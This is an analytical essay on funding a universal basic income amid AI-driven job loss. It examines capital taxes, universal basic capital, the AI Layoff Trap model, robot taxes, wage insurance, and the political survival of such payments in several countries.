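But Growiec and colleagues are right that it matters where the extra 100 comes from. If the government charged each person 50 to pay for it, they would be back where they started. If it taxed both at 40 percent and paid each of them 20, they would have 26 and 74, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.24. Taxing only capital income would usually reduce inequality further, because capital ownership is much more unequal than wages.

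### Keeping up with growth, and keeping hold of the tax base

A fixed payment would soon shrink relative to a fast-growing economy. If output grew by 10 percent a year after inflation, a payment worth 11 percent of GDP would be worth about 4 percent after ten years. Recipients could still buy the same goods, but they would have a shrinking share of what machines had added. Growiec and colleagues would index the payment to income from capital, so that it rose with both output and capital's share of it. They expect owners of capital to lobby for a slower increase.

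Owners could also move their profits abroad. Jimmy Jean (2026), chief economist of the Canadian financial group Desjardins, argues in *Universal Basic Income: Still a Utopian Response to AI* that governments have relied on taxing labour because workers find it hard to move abroad. A company that has replaced its staff with AI can register its profits in whichever country taxes them least. Governments have agreed on a global minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational companies, but it has many exceptions, and Jean thinks the rate is far below what a basic income would need.

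He sets three more conditions. The gains from AI must be large and lasting, governments must be able to find and tax them, and the cost of helping displaced workers must not use up all the gains. The last condition is a weaker objection than he suggests, since helping displaced workers is the main purpose of the payment. But an ageing country that had counted on AI to rescue its pensions could not also spend that money on displaced workers.

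Physical capital is easier to tax than Jean's argument implies, because a company can move a patent to another country much more easily than a data centre. If Growiec and colleagues are right about where income will go, more of the tax base will be physical capital with a known location and measurable electricity use. But companies can still build their next data centre in the country with the lowest tax, so governments would still have to cooperate.

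Countries could also tax companies according to where they sell, since customers rarely move to lower a supplier's taxes. This matters most to countries that import their AI. If foreigners own the chips, the profits go abroad, and the local government may have little to tax except what its own residents buy.

### How capable would AI have to be?

Nayebi estimates how productive AI must be to make the $12,000 payment affordable, assuming that machines can do 42 percent of tasks and that running costs use up 60 percent of AI income. If the government collects 14.5 percent of what is left, about the effective federal tax rate on American corporations, AI must be 5.6 times as productive at those tasks as automation was before AI. If the government collects a third, AI must be 3.2 times as productive.

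The first answer cannot be right, because no level of AI productivity would be enough at a 14.5 percent tax rate. Out of each dollar of AI income, 40 cents remain after costs, and the government would collect 5.8 cents of that. Even if AI income made up the entire GDP, revenue would be 5.8 percent of GDP, about half of what the payment costs. At a one-third rate, the government would collect 13.2 cents per dollar, and AI income would have to reach 83 percent of GDP to cover the payment.

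Nayebi argues that governments should not simply wait for better AI, because the share of the income they can collect matters so much. The corrected arithmetic strengthens this argument, since at current corporate tax rates and these running costs, AI could make a country immensely rich without raising enough tax revenue to fund a basic income of $1,000 a month.

### A share instead of a payment

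Universal basic capital (UBC) would give people a share of the capital instead of taxing its owners each year. Growiec and colleagues see two advantages over a basic income. Returns on the share rise with the economy without an indexing formula, and ownership itself becomes more equal. A very high tax on capital could produce the same distribution of income, but a small group would still own the machines and have a strong incentive to evade the tax.

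Someone would first have to provide the fund's shares. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year, the limit Alaska sets for its own fund, would need $64 trillion to give every American adult $12,000 a year. That is more than twice US GDP, or $240,000 for each adult.

A government could build up a fund by buying shares while it can still tax wages. Share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect, so the fund would do especially well only if AI turned out to be more profitable than expected. That is also when wages would be most likely to collapse, so Korinek and Lockwood value such a fund mainly as insurance. If AI fell short of expectations, the returns would be modest, but people would still have their jobs.

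The alternative is to make companies hand over shares. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Mark Garman under which large firms would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, and the fund would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. For existing owners this is a one-off tax. It would not change how much they have already invested, but they might invest less in future if they expected another.

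Control of the shares matters as much as their value. If people could sell them, those in debt would sell first, and ownership would gradually concentrate again. Growiec and colleagues would therefore ban sales. Under a ban, people would have an income but no capital they could use to start a business or get through an emergency.

A ban also leaves open who votes at shareholders' meetings. If a public fund held the votes, the government could influence every large company, and might favour profits over safety or competition because its citizens' incomes depended on those profits. If the company's founders kept the votes, people would own a right to income but have no say over how the machines were used. Alaska's experience shows that a legislature can cut a dividend even when the fund is healthy. Shares held in individuals' names would be harder to take away, though a government could still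 tax the returns.

### What the heads of AI companies propose

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who all lead AI companies, have suggested ways to share the gains from AI. Knight (2026) collects their recent statements in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, an article for BIEN.

Altman, the head of OpenAI, has moved from cash towards ownership. In a podcast interview, he described "universal basic compute", in which "everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute" (Business Insider, *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*). People could use, resell or give away their slice. In May 2026 he said that a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", and called for "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks reports. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposes taxes on automated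 labour and a national wealth fund that AI companies would partly finance, according to The Next Web (2026).

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggests "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". Musk, whose companies develop AI and humanoid robots, wants the federal government to send cheques large enough to provide a "universal HIGH INCOME". In his post of 17 April 2026, reprinted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, he names no tax to pay for them.

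All three have a stake in the subject. People who expect a generous income may object less to losing their jobs, and so be less likely to support limits on AI. AI companies also sell compute, so paying people in compute would tie their incomes to the industry's success. Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind would make citizens dependent on companies.

The taxes Amodei proposes would fall partly on his own company and its shareholders, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-interest. But capital gains tax is normally due only when an owner sells. Founders who keep their shares and borrow against them could postpone the tax for decades, while displaced workers would need the money immediately.

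### Would a "universal high income" cause inflation?

Musk argues that there will be no inflation because AI and robots will increase output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". The principle is sound. If people have 10 percent more to spend and shops have 10 percent more to sell, average prices need not rise. A payment funded entirely by taxes also adds much less to total spending than one funded with new money.

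Timing is the first difficulty. If the government created $3.2 trillion in new money a year and people spent it, spending would rise by about 11 percent of GDP in the first year. To keep prices steady, output would have to grow by about as much that year, but it normally grows by about 2 percent. Paying every adult a high income of $100,000 would have taken 91 percent of GDP in 2024. The same payments would take 9 percent of GDP in an economy ten times as large, but reaching that size would take 24 years at 10 percent growth and 116 years at 2 percent.

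Stable average prices could also hide a large change in what people can afford. Suppose every household spends 1,500 a month on rent and 1,500 on manufactured goods, and robots then cut the price of those goods by 80 percent, to 300. Each household now has another 1,200 to bid for housing. If the number of homes in popular cities cannot grow, rents there could rise to as much as 2,700. At that rent, households would spend the same 3,000 on the same goods and homes, and landlords would receive the whole gain.

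Rents would rise less if people spent the savings on more goods. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues formally that automation pushes up the price of scarce assets only if it leaves money or resources free after people buy more of the cheaper goods. If the goods became 80 percent cheaper and people bought five times as many, they would have nothing extra to spend on rent. The paper relied heavily on AI and its proofs had not been fully checked, but this example needs only arithmetic.

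Musk could therefore be right about inflation but wrong that the payment would give everyone a high income. Building more homes would help where land is available, and elsewhere a tax on land values could return part of the landlords' gain to everyone else.

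## Should governments slow the loss of jobs instead?

A basic income would help people who lose their jobs to machines, but it would not save the jobs. Some economists would rather tax automation so that firms replace fewer workers. There is a reasonable case for a small or temporary tax, mainly because older workers find it hard to change occupations. The case for a large tax depends on a much less certain claim, that layoffs remove spending that nobody else replaces.

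In *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) objects that Sam Altman and other supporters of a basic income treat mass job loss as inevitable. Edwards would improve unemployment benefits, make it easier to join a union and raise the lowest wages. These measures would make jobs better and losing one less frightening. But they would not reduce what an employer gains by replacing a worker, and higher wages would increase that gain.

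### The AI Layoff Trap

"The AI Layoff Trap" (March 2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, gives a reason for governments to slow automation itself. Workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but most of the worker's lost spending would have gone to other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for workers, or even for the owners of firms as a group.

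In one of their examples, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and people who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their lost wages through new work or benefits. Suppose the wage for a task is 100. Replacing the worker saves the firm 70. The worker's income falls by 70, so the worker spends 35 less in the sector. If the sector has seven equal firms, the one that replaced the worker loses 5 in sales and its rivals together lose 30. If the sector has very many firms, the one that replaced the worker loses almost no sales.

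Firms do not automate every task, because some are harder to hand over to AI than others. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks, and the cost of integrating AI rises steadily from zero for the easiest to 100 for the hardest. With very many firms in the market, each one automates 700 tasks, stopping when the next would cost more than 70. If the firms decided together, they would also count the 35 in lost sales from each automated task, and would stop at 350 tasks.

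| For each firm | All firms automate 350 tasks | All firms automate 700 tasks | One firm stops at 350, the rest automate 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved, less the price of AI | 24,500 | 49,000 | 24,500 |
| Integration costs | 6,125 | 24,500 | 6,125 |
| Lost sales | 12,250 | 24,500 | 24,500 |
| Change in profit | +6,125 | 0 | −6,125 |

When every firm automates 700 tasks, owners are no better off than before AI arrived, and workers lose twice as much income as they would if every firm automated 350. The last column shows why no firm holds back alone. It would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would give up some of the savings from automation. A voluntary agreement would also fail, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

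### Why a basic income does not slow firms down

Suppose a basic income leads people to spend an extra 10,000 at every firm. Profits rise by 10,000 in all three columns, so a firm that automates 700 tasks still earns more than one that stops at 350. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because a firm that keeps 80 percent of its profit still does best by maximizing that profit. Giving workers shares in their employers helps only slightly. With seven firms, even giving workers all the profits would reduce automation only from 65 to 61 percent of tasks, because workers would spend most of the money elsewhere.

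A tax of 35 on each automated task does work in the model. It charges each firm for the sales that other firms lose when it automates a task, so each firm stops at 350 tasks. The tax raises 12,250 per firm. If the government divided this equally among workers, they would spend half of it in the sector. Each firm would then make the same profit as when all firms automated 700 tasks, and workers' incomes would be 36,750 higher per firm.

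In *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs*, the basic income campaigner Scott Santens objects that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built their result into the model by defining a basic income as a fixed addition to spending. He thinks a secure income would help people retrain or hold out for a better job, and so recover more of their lost wages. The OpenResearch trial offers little support for this, since it found no significant increase in education and no overall improvement in job quality.

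The tax that pays for the basic income gives Santens a better argument. If the government taxes earnings at 40 percent, a worker who loses a wage of 100 also stops paying 40 in tax. The sales lost for each automated task then fall from 35 to 21, as long as the government replaces the missing revenue with money that people would otherwise have saved. The best rate of automation for the firms as a group rises from 35 to 49 percent. Firms in a crowded market would still automate 70 percent, because they were already ignoring the lost sales. Like better unemployment benefits, the basic income and its tax would make layoffs less harmful but not less common.

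### Would someone else do the spending?

The example assumes wages stay at 100. If layoffs cut them to 60, replacing a worker would save only 30, and firms would automate less. But each automated task would still cost the sector 21 in sales, and a firm would still ignore nearly all of that loss. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that falling wages shrink the problem but do not end it. If wages fell all the way to the price of AI, firms would have no reason to replace anyone, but the people who kept their jobs would be poor.

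The basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits in the sector matters more. Replacing a worker on an easy task saves 70, so if owners spent half of that in the sector, they would make up for the 35 that the worker no longer spends. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that firms would still automate too much, because the last task a firm automates costs 70 to integrate, which uses up the whole saving and leaves owners nothing extra to spend.

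But the 70 goes to engineers and suppliers, and if they also spent half their income in the sector, they would replace the missing 35. The trap therefore arises only if the money goes to people who save it or spend it outside the sector. That is plausible if very rich owners save most of their profits, or if a country buys its AI from abroad. However, the model leaves out central banks, which can usually respond to a general fall in spending by cutting interest rates.

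Lower prices could also help. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht responds to a similar prediction of an endless spiral of AI layoffs by arguing that falling prices are the "natural brake". When supply goes up, prices fall and people buy more. Suppose AI raises a sector's output by 70 percent while layoffs reduce spending on its goods by 20 percent. Prices then fall by 53 percent. Someone who keeps a job at the same pay can buy more than twice as much of these goods, but someone whose income drops to 30 percent of their old wage can buy 36 percent less. Falling prices can prevent a collapse in sales and still leave the people who lost their jobs much poorer.

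Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that more productive AI makes the excess automation worse, because each firm also hopes to win customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when all firms automate. But they measure the results in money, and they accept that cheaper goods could still leave people better off overall. They add that if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. They doubt that displaced workers will find better-paid jobs, because workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

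One sign of the trap would be falling profits in industries that were laying off many people. Layoffs have not reached that scale, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

### Small taxes for a few decades

Earlier research on robot taxes supports much lower rates, for a different reason. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models a government that wants to help workers in routine jobs, whose wages fall as robots get cheaper. The government knows what people earn but not what they could earn, so if it gives generous support to everyone who earns 20,000, an engineer can work a few hours a week, earn 20,000 and collect the support too.

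A tax on robots raises routine workers' wages and lowers the engineer's. The engineer has to work longer to earn the 20,000, so the trick is less tempting and the government can give routine workers more. A small tax does the economy little harm because the first robots it deters were barely worth buying, but a large one also stops firms from buying much more useful robots.

Guerreiro and his co-authors calculated that the best tax on a robot's price for the United States was 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and zero after that. (Their detailed results give 8.5, 3.1 and 0.8 percent for the first three decades.) The tax protects people who chose a routine occupation before robots threatened it and can no longer switch. Young people can still learn something else, and too much support for routine workers would discourage them from doing so.

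Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used estimates of how robots affect wages instead of simulating several generations. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Costinot and Werning also found that small, positive taxes were best and identified conditions under which the best tax falls as automation advances.

The model of Guerreiro and colleagues starts in 1988, and on its timeline the robot tax should have ended in 2017. AI could justify a new one if it made another group of mid-career workers redundant. But the model assumes that machines make non-routine workers more productive and that young people can move into those jobs. Neither assumption holds if AI also replaces programmers and analysts. Under full automation, the best robot tax in the model is zero because there are no wages from routine work left to protect.

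A tax of 35 on AI that costs 30 is far larger than any of these. The difference arises mainly because the economy in the robot-tax model uses everything it produces, so nobody runs short of customers. Until there is evidence of a shortage of customers, the smaller rates are a better guide.

Governments could start by taxing workers and machines more equally. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective American tax rate at 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment. Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $110 with a machine, and each tax is added to the price. The worker then costs $125.50 and the machine $115.50, so the firm automates even though the machine costs $10 more before tax. Equal tax rates would prevent this waste without penalising useful machines, but they would not save a job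 that AI could do for $30.

A tax on automated tasks would also be difficult to collect. An established firm's payroll records show how many people it has dismissed, but a new firm that has used AI from the start has no dismissals to count. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats how to define AI companies and activities as a persistent question. Firms could also move their automated work to a country without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest border charges like those some governments have designed for carbon.

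### Helping workers move, or paying employers to keep them

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If a programmer who earned 100,000 accepts a job at 60,000, a scheme that covers half the loss adds 20,000 a year. The payment gives the programmer a reason to go back to work soon, but it does not stop the layoff.

Wage insurance replaces part of the earnings that workers lose when they move to a lower-paid job. The United States has offered it to workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify with slightly younger ones. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the researchers concluded that the programme paid for itself. A randomised trial in Canada in the 1990s offered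 displaced workers three-quarters of their lost earnings for up to two years if they quickly found a full-time job, but the offer increased full-time employment only slightly.

Both studies took place in economies where other jobs were available. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't get hired, and a two-year payment is little help if wages have fallen permanently.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends stronger unemployment insurance instead of subsidies for particular jobs, because nobody knows which jobs AI will take. Geoffrey Hinton suggested about ten years ago that people should stop training as radiologists, but radiology is now more popular than ever. A government that had subsidised radiologists' wages would have wasted the money. Unemployment insurance avoids this mistake, though American benefits usually last only about six months.

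A government could also pay employers to keep their staff. In the layoff model, a subsidy of 35 for each task still done by a worker has the same effect on firms as a tax of 35 on each automated task. But the subsidy costs 22,750 per firm, while the tax raises 12,250. Nearly half of the subsidy, 10,500, goes to jobs the firm would have kept anyway.

Such waste can be much worse in practice. In 2020 the American government lent small businesses money through the Paycheck Protection Program and wrote off most loans if the businesses kept paying their workers. David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and that each job preserved for a year cost at least $169,000. The programme was an emergency measure that nearly every small business could use, so a more selective one should cost less per job.

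Retention schemes also work best when the trouble is temporary. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italian payments to workers whose employers cut their hours during the recession that began in 2008. The payments saved jobs, but the effect disappeared soon after they ended. If a machine can permanently replace a worker, the government has to keep paying the subsidy indefinitely or accept that the job will go.

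### The cost of waiting

Santens wants machines to take over work as fast as they safely can, with a tax that shares the gains instead of discouraging automation. Slower automation would leave less to share. If output grows by 8 percent a year, a basic income set at 11 percent of output more than doubles in ten years. If a tax on automation reduces growth to 5 percent, the payment in the tenth year is about a quarter smaller than it would be with 8 percent growth.

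This reply is weaker if the layoff trap is real, because firms then gain nothing from the extra automation. The reply also assumes that the government will share the gains. In a VoxEU summary of their robot-tax research, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles explain that technical progress could always make everyone better off if a government could set a separate fixed tax or payment for each type of worker. In practice, governments lack the information to do this, and politics also limits what they can do.

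A slower pace is therefore most valuable to people who would lose their wages before any dividend was paid. A 58-year-old machinist may gain more from keeping a job for seven more years than from a larger dividend in twenty. An 18-year-old has more to gain from faster growth, but only if the dividend is paid.

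## Would governments adopt such an income, and would it last?

No national government has promised its people an income large enough to live on without work. In 2026 ministers in Britain and Germany said the idea needed thought, while laws in several American states stopped cities from trying it. Many voters like a basic income but stop supporting it when they are told about the taxes it would require. A government that did adopt one could also cut it later, and people whose labour nobody needed might find it hard to prevent the cut.

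### Cautious words in Britain and Germany

Lord Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the country would have to "soft-land" industries that disappear because of AI, with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong retraining. Rogelberg reports that Stockwood had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. He gave no amount or date. A payment limited to workers in the affected industries would not be universal.

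In March, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger of the conservative CDU, described a universal basic income as part of the solution to upheaval in the labour market, but added that people need purposeful activity and can't just stay at home watching videos, osna.fm reported. By October he had dropped the phrase "unconditional basic income" because he thought it was too loaded, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He still wanted to examine the concept, but what he proposed was a tax on AI businesses' revenue to pay for retraining. Experts interviewed in Kipper's (2026) *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* objected that such a tax would threaten medium-sized firms and make Germany less competitive.

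On 2 November a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether Germany would need a basic income if AI took people's jobs. Merz leads the CDU, which usually rejects the idea. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*, he said he had always been somewhat reserved about it and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about many of these questions in the coming years. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, an article for BIEN, takes this to mean that basic income deserves serious consideration, which is more favourable than what Merz said.

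Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate 800,000 jobs within 15 years and create about as many, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026). Germany has about 46 million people in work, so AI would eliminate less than 2 percent of jobs. If Nahles is right, the country mainly needs to help people change occupations and does not need a measure as drastic as a universal basic income.

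Jurgen De Wispelaere, a critic of Atkinson's participation income, warned in 2016 that basic income attracts a lot of "cheap" political support from politicians who praise the idea without committing money or influence to it. The remarks of 2026 fit that description, though it is new for a conservative chancellor to answer the question without saying no.

### Ireland pays 2,000 artists

Ireland has introduced a basic income, but only for arts workers. From August 2022 to February 2026, the government paid €325 a week to 2,000 of them, chosen at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants (Baker, 2026, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*). It then announced a permanent scheme at the same rate. The government introduced the payments because artists' incomes are unstable, and automation had little influence on the decision.

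The Irish Government's *Minister O'Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme* (2026) cites an estimate that each euro spent on the pilot returned €1.39 to society. Most of that return was the monetary value analysts assigned to recipients' improved well-being, which is a real benefit but does not give the government revenue to fund the next round.

The new scheme runs in three-year cycles, and an artist can receive the money in only three years out of six. More than 10,000 people applied for the 2,000 places. Applicants needed three approved proofs of professional practice. The Irish Government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* warned that even eligible artists were not entitled to the payment.

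The government had promised to start paying all 2,000 before the end of 2026. *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that it had accepted only 780 people by mid-October and told another 450 in November that they had places. By 4 December the total was 1,247, and officials were holding back the remaining places until they settled the last appeals. *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that rejected applicants called the process "maddening". Deciding who counts as an artist has caused Ireland the kind of problem that critics foresaw in Atkinson's participation income.

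Baker points out that the "permanent" programme is just as temporary for each recipient as the pilot was. Paying 2,000 people for a full year also costs only about €34 million, whereas paying all of Ireland's roughly 4.2 million adults the same amount would cost about €71 billion. The scheme's survival is therefore weak evidence about whether Ireland would pay everyone.

### American states that ban local programmes

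At least five American states have forbidden their cities and counties to pay a guaranteed income. Arkansas passed the first ban in 2023, according to Capital & Main. *States Are Banning Guaranteed Income Programs* (Hammon, 2024) reports that South Dakota, Idaho and Iowa followed in 2024, after local governments across the country had launched more than 100 pilots in six years. Kansas joined them in 2025.

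The Kansas law covers any programme of regular cash payments that uses local tax revenue and that federal law does not require. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Prohibition on Guaranteed Income Programs* (2025), a city can run such a programme only if the state legislature expressly approves it. In South Dakota, the attorney general must sue a county that disobeys. Route Fifty's *States take aim at local basic income programs* (2024) also describes a bill that exempts programmes whose recipients must look for work, do a job or attend training, so its sponsors evidently objected more to the lack of a work requirement than to the cash payments. Texas had no ban when Harris County prepared to launch a pilot in April 2024, but the state's attorney general stopped the pilot with a lawsuit.

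The Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group based in Florida, has led the campaign for these laws. Its paper *Why States Should Ban Universal Basic Income Schemes* (Crocker, 2024) argues that the programmes discourage work, trap people in dependency and cost taxpayers millions. The OpenResearch trial, in which recipients worked slightly less, supports the first claim better than the second. On cost, *Iowa Legislature bans funding for "guaranteed income" programs* (Axios, 2024) reports that local governments in central Iowa paid for part of their pilot with federal pandemic money and that private groups also contributed.

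Some opposition also comes from Democrats. The Democratic governor of Kansas wrote that she usually favoured local control but feared that a guaranteed income would raise already high property taxes (Kelly, 2025, *Messages from the Governor*). She let the ban become law without her signature. In February 2026 a state senator proposed repealing it (Holscher, 2026, *Senate Bill No. 468*).

Supporters are still pursuing a guaranteed income. Legislators for Guaranteed Income's *Guaranteed Income Policies Proposed at the State Level* (2026) counts proposals in more than half the states, though proposing a bill is much easier than passing one. In *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, the columnist Smith (2026) writes that the movement spread to cities in 35 states but has since been "on life support".

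State bans on basic income show how much resistance a small payment without a work requirement can provoke while jobs are plentiful. They could not stop Congress from creating a national basic income.

### Support falls when taxes come up

In August 2020 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult citizen, whether or not they work. Forty-five percent were in favour and 54 percent against. About two-thirds of adults under 30 supported it, while nearly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over opposed it.

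Public support for a basic income depends heavily on how it is funded. In a 2017 Ipsos MORI survey for the University of Bath, 49 percent of British adults supported a basic income that would cover basic needs. Support fell to 37 percent if it meant cuts to existing benefits, 30 percent if it meant higher taxes, and 22 percent if it meant both.

People are more willing to have others pay for a basic income than to pay for it themselves. In a 2018 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48 percent of Americans supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Fewer than half of these supporters would accept higher taxes to fund it, but 80 percent wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay more.

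Pollsters who mention higher taxes rarely tell people how much of the tax they would get back. Under the flat-tax scheme described earlier, someone with an income of $50,000 would gain about $5,100 a year. A person who hears only about the tax may oppose a plan that would make them better off. But a campaign against a basic income would focus almost entirely on the tax, so the lower support found when polls mention taxes is probably the better guide to a referendum.

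All three surveys predate ChatGPT. They measure what people thought of a basic income when most expected to keep working, and widespread job losses could change their minds.

### Why no country has a full basic income

Cost is the first obstacle. Existing benefits go mainly to people with low incomes or special needs, so cutting them to fund a basic income would take money from people who need it. In 2017 the OECD calculated what would happen if governments abolished most cash benefits for people below pension age and shared the savings equally. In the United Kingdom, each working-age adult would have received about £230 a month, roughly a third of the poverty line, while many people on disability or housing benefits would have lost far more than that.

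A government could let people choose the larger of their old benefits and the basic income. That protects those who would otherwise lose money, but it raises the cost again and keeps the offices and means tests that a basic income was supposed to replace.

Supporters also disagree about what a basic income should replace. Many on the right hope to replace the welfare state with a single payment, while many on the left want the payment in addition to public services and disability benefits. They can agree on the general idea but not on a bill, and a similar split helped to defeat President Nixon's plan.

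Large-scale automation would weaken some of these obstacles. Output would be larger, more voters would expect to benefit, and fewer people would have a wage to tax. But it would not settle supporters' disagreement about what the payment should replace.

### People nobody needs

When workers such as train drivers or miners strike, employers lose money and governments lose revenue, so both have a reason to give way. Governments have also needed ordinary people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that nineteenth-century European elites extended the vote largely because they feared revolution. If machines produced the goods and guarded the government, people living on a basic income would have much less to bargain with.

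Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop this argument in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025) by comparing AI with oil. A government funded by oil can raise revenue without a healthy, educated population, and many such governments have neglected their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people. In response, they propose developing AI that makes workers more useful, spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions.

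In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone planning to seize it. Economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. As AI replaces workers and officials, the pressure to serve people weakens, and losing influence in one area makes further losses in others more likely. For example, companies with hardly any employees could use their growing wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and voters would have fewer ways to push back.

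In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, the computer scientist Bryson (2025) argues that a job gives people security because somebody depends on them. In Bryson's view, people cut off from the recognised economy become "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants", and a government that runs short of money can stop paying them. Bryson would rather raise minimum wages and improve working conditions. That could help while employers still want workers, but a higher minimum wage does nothing for someone nobody would hire even at the old wage.

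Oil states are the closest thing to a test, and the evidence is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, reported in 2011 that greater dependence on oil had not made them less democratic. Kuwait and Qatar spend generously on citizens whose taxes they do not need, but foreigners do most of the work there and get little of the money. Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of extra spending in 2011 as uprisings spread through the region, which suggests that its rulers still feared their people. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has saved much of the revenue in a public fund.

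The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Drago and Laine's: revenue that does not depend on workers is dangerous where institutions are weak, and much less so where voters already control the government. But every oil state still relies on human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and a government with automated security forces would not have that restraint.

### What protects a payment

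State pensions are the best reason for optimism. Pensioners cannot strike, yet governments have paid them for generations. The political scientist Andrea Campbell showed in 2003 that Social Security, the American state pension, helped turn older people into unusually active voters, who then defended it. A basic income would have even more recipients, who might defend it in the same way.

Pensioners have advantages that people on a basic income might lack. Workers tolerate the cost of pensions because they have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves, and most pensioners feel that they earned the money. Pensioners also live in countries that still need most adults to work. The history of pensions shows that votes can protect people without jobs in such a country, but leaves open whether votes would be enough where hardly anyone had a job.

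Whether an income lasts also depends on what happens if lawmakers do nothing. Social Security continues, and rises with prices, unless Congress votes to change it. In 2021 Congress paid most American families up to $300 a month for each child, with no work requirement. Child poverty fell to 5.2 percent that year, partly because of these payments. But the law covered only one year, supporters could not find the votes to renew it, and child poverty more than doubled in 2022. Alaska's dividend shrank after yearly bargaining replaced a formula, and Iran's lost its value because nobody had tied it to prices.

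#### Constitutional rights

Robert Theobald wanted to put a guaranteed income into the constitution, and there is a good case for doing so. Social Security has no such protection. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled that workers have no property right to future benefits, however much they have paid in. In 1983 Congress voted to raise the full retirement age gradually from 65 to 67.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and politicians have cut only the dividend. A constitutional right to a basic income would also need a formula for setting the amount, because a right only to a dignified life, like the one Swiss voters rejected, lets parliament choose the amount. Even with a formula, the right would protect the income only if the government obeyed the courts.

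#### Shares in people's own names

Governments have taken people's own property as well as their benefits, though people may defend their property more fiercely. In 2008 Argentina moved the savings in private pension accounts into the state system. Two years later Hungary told workers that they would lose their claim to a future state pension if they kept their private accounts, and nearly all of them gave the accounts up. Both governments were short of money. Individual ownership makes a cut more visible and gives people a claim to take to court. This helps in an ordinary budget squeeze but protects people much less against a determined government.

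#### Agreeing before the winners are known

The economist Ioana Marinescu, who studied Alaska's dividend, worries that people who get rich from AI will ask afterwards why they should pay for other people's problems. But she told Rogelberg that nobody yet knows exactly who will win or lose. People who could end up on either side have a reason to agree on a payment in advance, much like buying insurance.

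A government could start with a small payment tied to income from capital, as Growiec and colleagues suggest, instead of paying a full basic income at once. The payment would stay small if AI produced less than expected. A later parliament could repeal the payment, but would have to take money from people used to receiving it, many of whom would still have jobs and could strike.

### When the machines belong to another country

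None of these protections helps people who lose their jobs to machines abroad. The Philippines is the clearest example. Its call centres and other outsourcing firms employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned about $38 billion, mostly from foreign clients. That was roughly 8 percent of the country's GDP, or about $21,000 per worker.

Suppose an American bank pays a Manila call centre $21,000 a year for one agent, then switches to an American AI service that costs $5,000. The bank saves $16,000 and the AI company earns $5,000, and the United States can tax both. The Philippines loses the whole $21,000 and collects no tax on the AI service, because its tax on foreign digital services covers only those bought by its own residents.

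Filipinos would gain from cheap AI in other ways, such as better medical advice. The peso might also fall, which would make the country's other exports cheaper and create some jobs. But these gains would not give the government new revenue to pay the displaced workers.

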